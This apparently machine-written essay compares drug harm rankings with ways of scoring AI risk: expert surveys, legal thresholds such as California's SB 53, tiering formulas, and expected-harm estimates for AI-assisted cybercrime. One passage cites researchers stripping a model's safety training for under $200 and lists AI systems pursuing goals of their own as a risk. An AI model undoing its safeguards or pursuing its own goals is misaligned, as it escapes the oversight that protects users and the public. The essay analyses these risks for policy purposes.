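A German study gives some idea of how much the choice of group matters. In *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, Bonnet, Specka and colleagues (2022) compared the EU panel's weights with weights they collected from 36 addiction specialists and from 44 patients in treatment for drug dependence.

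| Kind of harm | EU panel | German specialists | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm to users | 25.9% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Psychological harm to users | 16.0% | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| Social harm to users | 11.2% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Physical and psychological harm to others | 11.6% | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| Social harm to others | 35.5% | 18.3% | 12.3% |

The patients gave social harm to others about a third of the weight that the EU panel gave it. Yet when Bonnet and colleagues applied the EU weights to the German ratings, the order of the drugs hardly changed. Both the specialists and the patients had placed heroin and cocaine above alcohol, mainly because of how they scored the drugs rather than the weights they used.

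The British scores are more sensitive to the split between harm to users and harm to others, because alcohol is so far ahead on harm to others. Crack overtakes alcohol once harm to users carries about 70% of the weight. The German specialists gave harm to users 69%, and the patients gave it 74%. With the patients' split, crack would score about 67 on the British figures and alcohol about 64. This calculation is rough, because it keeps the British weights within each half and the Germans were not weighing the same ranges of harm. But it shows that people with direct experience of drugs can hold values that would change the headline result, so the objection to expert weights stands. Publishing the weights, as the British panel did, at least lets other people substitute their own.

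Leaving out benefits is also a value judgment. According to Caulkins and colleagues, alcohol is legal because people value its pleasures, and it does so much harm partly because so many people enjoy it. Policy ignores the pleasures of other drugs, but they attribute this to politics and see no reason for analysts to do the same. Nutt and colleagues note that alcohol and tobacco also bring jobs and tax revenue, which the panels left out along with the pleasures.

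Adding benefits to the scale would be difficult because patients and specialists can disagree about them. Bonnet and colleagues found that patients rated the benefits of heroin, cocaine, amphetamines, nicotine and cannabis significantly higher than specialists did. They suspect that addiction distorted the patients' ratings. That may be so, but a benefit rating should include pleasure, and the specialists may also have been biased, since they rated methadone, which doctors use to treat heroin dependence, as less harmful than the patients did.

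### Why the harms may not add up

A weighted sum also requires *mutual preferential independence*, which means that how much a step on one criterion matters, compared with a step on another, must not depend on the scores for the rest. Caulkins and colleagues argue that the criterion of dependence fails this test. People depend on water, but it does them no damage, and arsenic is deadly, but nobody craves it. A substance that is both addictive and poisonous is much worse than one that is only addictive or only poisonous, because people keep taking the poison.

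The 2010 weights illustrate the problem. If water scored 100 for dependence and 0 for everything else, it would get 5.7 points, about the same as magic mushrooms. If arsenic scored 100 for death and for physical damage from the substance itself, and 0 for everything else, it would get 9.2, about the same as ecstasy. A substance that scored 100 on all three and 0 on everything else would get only 14.9, roughly the score of benzodiazepines.

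This objection is much weaker if every criterion measures total harm, as in Canada. Hardly anyone takes arsenic for pleasure, so its total harm as a recreational drug would be close to zero. Dependence has most of its effect by making people take more of a drug, and the other criteria would already count the resulting deaths and crimes. The panel would need to score dependence only for what is bad about being dependent in itself, to avoid counting some of the damage twice. But a new drug, like a newly trained AI model, has no record of total harm, so its assessors have to predict how dangerous each use will be and how much use there will be, then multiply the two. Caulkins and colleagues accept that more complicated formulas could handle such interactions, though these would be harder for panels to fill in and for ministers to understand.

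### Nutt's reply

*Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (Medical Xpress, 2011) summarises the responses that the journal *Addiction* published alongside the critique. Nutt admitted that the 2007 model was imperfect but called the analysis "good enough to be useful". He also argued that every classification already reduces a drug's harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to working with such estimates.

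Nutt is right that a minister who puts a drug in Class B has, in effect, given it one score. But the minister can still weigh several scores in making that decision, just as a doctor choosing one treatment looks at blood pressure and kidney tests separately. Caulkins and colleagues replied that if the public finds several scales hard to grasp, that is a hurdle to overcome. Nutt's concession about 2007 did little to answer their complaints about the 2010 method, such as that it mixed harm per user with total harm.

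Whether the score is good enough depends on what governments would otherwise use. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, two Canadian researchers, thought the urgent task was to get governments to consider evidence at all, and that a country which used even these flawed scales would make a "quantum leap of progress". Ingeborg Rossow reported that Norwegian policymakers, like the public, saw illegal drugs as a bigger problem than alcohol, and hoped that publicising the comparison might change minds. The rankings seem well suited to that purpose, but much less suited to helping a minister predict what would happen if a drug changed class.

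Robin Room, an Australian researcher, brought the argument back to the law. National classifications rest on international treaties from 1961 and 1971, and Room credited Nutt and colleagues with starting an overdue debate about them. He wanted it to focus on the official schedules and what to do about them. Isidore Obot, from Nigeria, thought the model's value lay in how later researchers would improve it. The Canadian panel did improve the counting of users, but later rankings have made little progress on the links between drugs or the effects of changing the law.

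### The harm matrix

Caulkins and colleagues propose replacing the ranking with a *harm matrix*, which has a column for each kind of harm and no overall total. Each drug has at least two rows, one for its harms under the present law and another for its projected harms under a different legal status. A matrix could also compare street heroin with prescribed heroin, or cocaine at $150 a gram with cocaine at $50, even if nobody is proposing those changes.

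The following matrix, with invented figures, is for an imaginary drug.

| Legal status | Users | Overdose deaths a year | Dependent users | People in prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned (now) | 100,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Sold under licence (projected) | 300,000 | 150 | 30,000 | 100 |

Under licence the drug kills one user in 2,000 each year instead of one in 500, perhaps because its strength is predictable. Total deaths fall by only a quarter, because three times as many people use it. There are also 20,000 more dependent users and 2,900 fewer prisoners. Two ministers could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether to license the drug, but with the table they can see which gains and losses they weigh differently. A single score for the drug as it is now would leave out these effects of licensing.

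The matrix also has weaknesses. Its second row is a forecast, and experts may know even less about how many people would use a drug if it were legal than about its present harms. The matrix also lets a minister weigh the harms without stating the weights, whereas a panel has to write its weights down, so critics can challenge them. Caulkins and colleagues concede that a matrix cannot settle a decision, and that changing one drug's status may affect the harms of others. They offer it to inform policymakers' judgment.

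The two methods overlap. The 2010 panel's unweighted scores already formed a matrix of 20 drugs by 16 criteria, and Nutt and colleagues published a chart that breaks each drug's total down by criterion. A panel could publish such a matrix first, add rows for other policies, and give weighted totals separately for readers who want them.

### Too few schedules to choose from

Better information about harm may not help much if no available category is suitable. *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist* (Pozen and Lawrence, 2026), by the two American law professors who described the pluralism problem, argues that this is the case in the United States. The country's five schedules and the option of leaving a drug unscheduled offer only three models. Schedule I bans a drug except for limited research. Schedules II to V allow medical use under progressively looser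 controls. A drug outside the schedules faces no special federal drug controls, though other laws may apply. No schedule, for example, allows adults to buy a drug for pleasure under limits on its strength and advertising.

Cannabis shows the difficulty, because moving it from Schedule I to Schedule III would not let doctors prescribe it without approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and non-medical sales would remain federal crimes. Scientific American's *Trump administration officially reclassifies some marijuana products as less dangerous drugs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US government took state-licensed medical marijuana products out of Schedule I without legalising the drug for medical or recreational use under federal law. Britain's drug classes have a similar limit, since moving a drug from Class B to Class C no longer changes the maximum sentence for dealing.

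Pozen and Lawrence would add two schedules. One, for highly dangerous drugs, would permit measures such as supervised injection sites. The other would let companies sell milder drugs under controls on potency, additives, marketing and lobbying. Officials would also have to consider the drawbacks of prohibition and the religious, recreational and other benefits of non-medical use. In their longer article, they want to take scheduling away from the Drug Enforcement Administration and give people who use or prescribe the drugs a say in it.

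In *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, Gillespie and Oliva (2026) accept this framework but want more attention paid to how it would work in practice. Much of the power over drugs lies outside the schedules, with health agencies and prescribing regulators, so a new schedule would have to fit their rules.

More schedules would address the complaint that prohibition and a nearly free market are the only choices for non-medical use, but somebody would still have to compare drugs to decide which ones are mild enough to sell. Pozen and Lawrence suggest cannabis and psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, for the market schedule, and heroin and fentanyl for the harm reduction schedule. Their suggestions agree with the American panel's scores on at least psilocybin, heroin and fentanyl.

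## Scoring AI systems as the drug panels scored drugs

No panel seems to have scored a list of AI systems by harm, as Nutt's panels scored heroin, cannabis and alcohol. The nearest counterpart is a survey in which experts rated the kinds of harm that AI might do. The survey can't be used to sort AI systems into tiers, but it raises the same problems of weights and scales as the drug rankings, and some of them are worse for AI.

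### What 272 experts expect from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi procedure, as Nutt had in 2007. In September 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries answered online. They then saw the group's ratings and comments, and could change their own answers in October and again in November. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they felt qualified to judge, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

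For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For the next five years, an expert might put 60 points on minor harm and 10 on catastrophic harm. A chart defined the levels for ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or very large harm in another area, such as a global collapse of democracy.

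The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
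|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, they gave five risks a chance that high, but put every risk above 5%.

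In these figures, financial losses can amount to a catastrophe without a million deaths or a single disaster. One expert wrote that losses from discrimination by AI systems would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year. If losses add up over the five years, discrimination alone would reach $100 billion.

The risks also overlap. If 18 of them have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six at least 5%, the expected number that reach catastrophe is at least 2.1 (18 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05). One event could count under several risks, so this does not imply two separate disasters before 2031. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

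The experts differed more than the intervals in the table might suggest, because those intervals show only how uncertain each average is. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated it, the width of its interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Some experts must have put the chance of catastrophe close to zero, and others well above 40%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about such extreme outcomes, especially those with no historical precedent.

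### Why these ratings cannot fill tiers

The experts rated kinds of risk, not AI systems, as if a drug panel had ranked overdose, crime and family breakdown but never scored heroin. To put a particular model in a tier, a regulator would need to know how much of each risk came from that model, and nobody asked the experts this. For some risks, the question hardly makes sense. Competition between developers, for example, might lead companies to release unsafe systems, but nobody could measure a single system's share of that competition.

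If a panel scored AI systems itself, the severity ratings might not work as its weights. The drug panels used swing weighting, so each weight depended on how much harm the worst drug on the list did, whereas the AI ratings cover all the AI in the world. If a panel were comparing three programs that rank job applicants, none of which could help anyone build a weapon, weapons should have no weight in the comparison, however much the experts fear them.

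Nutt and colleagues could also check a few of their scores against outside data, such as death records. Nobody can check the AI forecasts against outcomes until late 2030, and even that check will be weak, because a 20% forecast is compatible with either result. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That may be good enough for deciding which risks deserve attention, but with an error that large, the right figure for a risk put at 20% could be 2%.

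Even small errors would matter if someone set a cutoff for these ratings. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so that risk could fall on either side of a 10% cutoff.

### Weights hidden in AI thresholds

The drug panels published their weights, but people who write thresholds for AI usually don't. A threshold that lists deaths next to a sum of money still implies a weight. Saeri and colleagues' catastrophe level pairs 1 million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death.

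California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Those thresholds work out to $20 million in property damage for each person killed or seriously injured, 200 times the figure in the Delphi study.

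Each text lists these figures as alternative ways to reach the same level, not as exchange rates, and the people who chose the numbers may never have divided one by the other. Saeri and colleagues say that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. But anyone who sorts risks with such a threshold still treats the paired outcomes alike.

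The implied values can also change by accident. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial bar for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, partly because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the number of deaths the same, so the implied value of a death rose tenfold. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the bar at 100 people or $1 billion, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. The later version lowered the number of people to 50 but kept the dollar figure, which doubled the implied value of each person.

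The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) treats one death as equal to five serious injuries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, copies California's numbers.

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied value per person |
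|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, start of "severe" | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Future of Life Institute, deaths | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Future of Life Institute, injuries | 500 serious injuries | $1 billion | $2 million |
| SB 53, earlier version | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
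| SB 53, as passed | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $100 million |

The highest value is about 1,000 times the lowest. Leaving a harm out gives it a weight of zero. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only casualties and property damage, so a hiring program that wrongly rejected every woman in California would not meet it. A defender of the law could fairly answer that other laws deal with discrimination, much as a defender of the drug classes can say that other laws deal with alcohol. The Delphi chart had no column for harm to animals or AI systems. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the low ratings for AI welfare that the experts thought it unimportant.

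Companies could reduce the guesswork by stating how much harm of each kind they would accept, but few come close to doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. The calculation was much like that of the 2010 drug panel, but it was applied to documents instead of AI systems. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable definitions.

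### Sums, highest ratings and products

Suppose an AI-run cyberattack seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. It falls below both of SB 53's limits, at 80% of the limit for people and 90% of the limit for property. A weighted sum that treated the two limits as equal amounts of harm would give the attack a score of 1.7, where reaching either limit alone scores 1. The law instead applies each limit separately, and exceeding either one is enough.

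Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a similar rule for AI tiers. Their lowest tier is for learning and allows open access, the middle one is for research and development, and the top one gives vetted organisations access to the most capable systems. An assessor would rate a system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the domain where it operates, and its declared use and safety record. The system's tier *T* is the highest of the four ratings:

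*T* = max{*T*(capability), *T*(autonomy), *T*(domain), *T*(use and safety)}

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, screens its products in much the same way. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. Each product gets a preliminary rating from 1 to 5, equal to the highest of its ratings for intended use, capability and autonomy. A program that recognises objects rates 1 for capability, but 3 overall if its purpose is to identify surgical instruments in a hospital. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities rates 5, and an independent committee must then approve a detailed assessment.

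This rule is easy to apply, and a safe score on one axis can't cancel a dangerous score on another. That makes sense when the tier determines how closely somebody must check a system. The rule still involves weights, though, since somebody at NVIDIA had to decide that transport and politics rate 3 and defence rates 4.

Setting a system's tier by its highest rating can also bias the tier upward when assessors make errors. Suppose a system deserves a 1 on all four of Toh and Jain's axes, and assessors have a 10% chance of overrating it on each, independently of the others. The chance that its tier is too high is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Underrating a system on one axis lowers its tier only if that axis alone has the highest rating.

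A tier based on the highest rating also doesn't reflect how risks combine. Toh and Jain write that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse or malfunction, but their formula puts a system rated 2 for both capability and autonomy in the same tier as one rated 2 for capability and 1 for autonomy.

Multiplying the ratings would reflect such combinations, and NVIDIA does this in its detailed assessment. For each hazard, engineers rate how often it will occur, from 1 to 4. They multiply that by a severity rating, which adds how long the hazard lasts to how suddenly it starts, and by an observability rating, which adds how hard it is to detect to how unpredictable it is. Each of these also runs from 1 to 4, so the product runs from 1 to 64. (An example in the framework gives disinformation a score of 49, which the published scale cannot produce. It may be a slip for 48.)

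Multiplying the scores suits the steps that lead to one harm, because a terrible event that can't happen poses no risk. But NVIDIA scores "high probability" only four times as high as "very low probability", while the real probabilities might differ by a factor of thousands. The severity rating also leaves out how many people the hazard affects and how badly, so a permanent fault that annoys one customer could outscore a temporary blackout in a city. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact scores give little insight and that engineers should use them to compare risks, but leaving out the number of victims would distort those comparisons too.

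Many experts would rather not use a single threshold for AI risk. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper published at Oxford, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts tended to disagree with setting a single threshold for unacceptable risk (average −0.67) or for training compute (−0.53). They generally preferred several types of threshold with different purposes. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking.

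They were most divided over whether some thresholds should use training compute. They agreed most strongly, at 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this omission may have made thresholds look desirable.

### Three AI systems with invented scores

In the following invented example, a panel has rated three AI systems from 0 to 100 on four kinds of harm, where 100 is the worst harm the panel thinks any AI system could do.

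| System | Serious attacks | Abuse of individuals | Unfair treatment | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model behind a service | 80 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Small downloadable image model | 0 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Hiring classifier | 0 | 0 | 70 | 10 |

The image model scores 60 for abuse because people use it to make fake sexual pictures of people they know. The hiring classifier causes almost only one kind of harm. The next table combines the scores in four ways and lists the weights in the same order as the columns above.

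| Rule | Frontier model | Image model | Hiring classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights (25, 25, 25, 25) | **45** | 35 | 20 |
| Sum, more weight on abuse (10, 50, 20, 20) | 37 | **46** | 16 |
| Sum, more weight on unfair treatment (10, 20, 60, 10) | 31 | 35 | **43** |
| Highest score on any harm | **80** | 60 | 70 |

If the top tier began at a weighted score of 40, each set of weights would put only one system in it, a different one each time. With equal weights on the other three harms, the hiring classifier scores higher than the frontier model once unfair treatment carries more than half of the total weight. A body responsible for equal treatment at work might well choose a weight that high.

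The ranking also depends on the rule for combining scores. With equal weights, the image model ranks above the hiring classifier because it does moderate harm of several kinds. The order reverses if each system is ranked by its highest score. Multiplying the scores would be useless here because both systems score 0 for serious attacks, so both would score 0 overall, regardless of how many people they hurt.

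All of these results depend on the frontier model's 80 for serious attacks, the score a real panel would find hardest to defend. If that 80 describes what the model could do if someone misused it, it is a hazard score. If the panel counted only attacks that had already happened, and the score fell to 10, the frontier model's equally weighted total would drop from 45 to 27.5, below the image model's 35. If systems were ranked by their highest single score, it would come last, with 50.

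The highest-score rule also needs a different kind of scale from the one the drug panels used, which automatically gave 100 to the worst drug on each criterion. If the AI panel used that scale, each of these three systems would score 100 on at least one criterion, so all three would rank as equally harmful under the rule.

### Objections that carry over from drugs

Scoring AI systems raises the same confusion between harm per use and total harm. The Delphi chart uses numbers of people for deaths and privacy breaches, but words such as "widespread" and "institutionalized" for discrimination. The hiring classifier's score of 70 is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show how many employers use the program.

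Some of the Delphi experts also objected, unprompted, that harm doesn't come from the system alone. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, and argued that holding the manufacturer responsible for stabbings would only lead to blunt knives. Another said that people who prompt a chatbot for hate speech are not its innocent victims. As with drugs, a panel can meet this objection by stating which users and conditions it assumed when scoring.

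Another expert asked what the harm of AI should be compared with. Some statistical estimates of kidney function are too high for certain groups of patients, so fewer of those patients get transplants and more die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Caulkins and colleagues raised the same problem about drug policy. SB 53 addresses a small part of this problem by excluding the risk from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

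The Delphi study improves on the drug panels in one respect, by scoring each risk again under a second scenario. But the experts had to imagine what pragmatic mitigations would involve, so two people may have rated quite different policies.

The objection to letting experts choose the weights is at least as strong for AI. About 79% of the experts who gave a region were from Europe or North America, and nobody asked people who had lost a job or a loan because of an AI system to rate the harms. Schuett and colleagues found that occupation also affects opinions about thresholds. Experts outside the private sector tended to favor using compute thresholds to decide which models need closer scrutiny (0.79), while those in the private sector leaned slightly against it (−0.17).

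### A harm matrix for one model

A harm matrix, with a row for each policy and no overall total, avoids some of these problems. For an AI model, the rows can be release conditions. The figures below are for one imaginary language model.

| Release condition | Users | Frauds a year | Chance of a major cyberattack in a year | Private conversations leaked a year | Copies a safety update reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
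| Service run by the developer (now) | 10 million | 2,000 | 0.5% | 50,000 | all |
| Downloadable weights (projected) | 3 million | 3,000 | 1% | 1,000 | some |

The number of frauds rises by half, even though the model has fewer users, because the rate rises from one per 5,000 users to one per 1,000. Leaks fall by 98% because people can run the model on their own computers instead of sending their conversations to a company. A fraud investigator and a doctor with confidential notes could accept every figure and still prefer different rows, because the investigator may care more about fraud and the doctor more about leaks.

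There are real reasons for the difference. As Toh and Jain explain, a developer that hosts a model can watch for abuse, cut off users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, but can do none of this to a downloaded copy. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. A safety test of the original model is therefore a poor guide to the altered versions people may use. Toh and Jain also list benefits that the matrix leaves out, such as independent research and versions for neglected languages. Simkin and colleagues agree that a downloadable model offers fewer chances to reduce risk, but don't think the remaining risk is always higher.

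Annual figures understate the difference between the rows because the developer can shut down the service but can't recall downloaded copies. Suppose it discovers after a year that the model is more dangerous than it thought. If it shuts down the service, the total chance of a major attack is the 0.5% from the first year. If people keep using the downloaded copies for five years, the chance of at least one major attack is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, nearly ten times as high. By contrast, a minister who regrets moving a drug to a lower class can at least move it back.

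Experts disagree about whether rules should reflect this difference. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, experts outside the private sector gave separate thresholds for open models an average score of 0.52, while those within it gave them −0.42. A regulator who rejects separate thresholds has to give both rows of the matrix the same tier. The alternative is to classify the model together with its release condition, much as Callaghan's bill put amphetamine in a higher class when it was prepared for injection.

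## Estimating expected harm from AI models

The figures in the harm matrix for a language model were invented. Filling in the matrix for a real model would require estimating how many more frauds and attacks people would commit with it, as would assigning the model to a tier based on expected harm. The fullest attempt so far, from July 2026, concluded that public access to one advanced model would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the threshold they then proposed doesn't depend on the result.

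### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the ideal limit for AI would be a *risk threshold*, the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Other industries already use them. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator treats the annual risk of death to a member of the public from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, an operator usually has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

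Capability thresholds that ignore how likely a harm is can be too strict or inconsistent with one another. A company might accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because it has no common unit for comparing the two.

Even so, Koessler and colleagues advise companies against making decisions on risk estimates alone, because the estimates are still so unreliable. They would use compute thresholds to pick out models for closer study, capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds to help companies decide where to set the capability thresholds. They also warn that a company has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would stop it from releasing its model.

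The Oxford memo of June 2025 gave expected harm a larger role by proposing to use it to define the tiers. Caputo and colleagues thought cybersecurity was a good place to start, because victims already report many attacks and AI will probably cause minor harms there before major ones. A developer would put a model in a provisional tier before training it, based on the planned compute and data, then check the tier during and after training and again before release. It would also check the tier if the threat changed, for example if somebody found a new way around the safeguards. Similarly, a street drug can become more dangerous when dealers start mixing it with something worse, even though the drug itself hasn't changed.

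Where Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios instead of numbers, they would reserve the top tier for systems that could bring about the whole scenario and use lower tiers for those that could bring about part of it. They also want a safety buffer at each border between tiers, so that a model just below it goes into the higher tier. The buffer would be wider where measurement is poorer and in the higher tiers.

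### Building an estimate step by step

The memo doesn't explain how to calculate expected harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method. They begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a small set of the most relevant ones. They then break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The third step is to estimate these quantities for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents.

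The fourth step is to choose a test of what a model can do, such as a set of hacking tasks ranked by difficulty. In the fifth, experts answer questions about imaginary models, such as how likely a criminal gang would be to succeed in writing its malware if a particular task were the hardest its model could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

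An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed, so small improvements at each step multiply. If an attack has seven steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 21% of the time (0.8⁷). If AI raises each step's chance to 90%, the whole attack succeeds 48% of the time.

Nuclear engineers have broken accidents down like this since the 1970s, but they can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, yet Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what that is.

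The method also takes a lot of work from experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. A single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts.

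Both groups rated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. In some cases, the two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase the total damage differed by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

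### A worked example from cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to turn this approach into minimum thresholds that every AI company could share. For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

*E* = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the expected harm with AI and without it, summed over all kinds of attack:

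*E*(added) = Σ [*N*(AI) × *P*(AI) × *h*(AI) − *N*(no AI) × *P*(no AI) × *h*(no AI)]

They then multiply this by a factor *s* for the release condition, where *s* is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service.

The subtraction addresses one of Caulkins and colleagues' objections to the drug rankings, that they measured present harm rather than the change a decision would cause. Here the decision is whether to release a model.

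For ransomware against large companies, for example, Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, half of them succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that the public has access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, and that attackers make 10% more attempts. If 60% of those extra 5,000 attempts succeed, the 3,000 additional successful attacks cost $12 billion. The 60% comes from a test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six runs out of ten.

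| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Low-skill malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
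| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft and extortion | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of more sophisticated attack | | | | $0.25 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows make up 73% of the total. Phishing alone accounts for 1.9 million thefts of $10,000 each, none of them close to a catastrophe. The estimate is high because it measures total harm, which includes many small, common crimes. Anterola and colleagues compare it with $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk, but they acknowledge that the legal threshold applies to a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total for many.

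The table assumes that AI helps only the extra attempts and that existing attackers keep succeeding at the old rate, but experienced criminals would probably use the model too. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, successes would rise from 25,000 to 33,000 a year, and the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same change in the first six rows raises the total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

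Leaving out defence causes an error in the other direction. The same model could help companies find and fix their weaknesses, but Anterola and colleagues set this benefit to zero. They calculate that if AI defences prevented 75% of the added harm from the four common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If the defences prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain.

### How far the baseline moves the answer

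Every figure in the table depends on an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti made that estimate by scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, and they included spending on security. Anterola and colleagues chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and losses so that the total would be $500 billion. They therefore treat the whole sum as losses from successful attacks, although part of it is spending on prevention.

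By contrast, the FBI received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, reporting only $16.6 billion in losses. Anterola and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because many victims never report a crime and the FBI's total doesn't cover the whole world. The first column of figures below shows their results scaled down to the FBI total anyway, to show how much they depend on which total is used. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

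| Release condition | Baseline 16.6 (FBI) | Baseline 100 | Baseline 500 | Baseline 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 4.5 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
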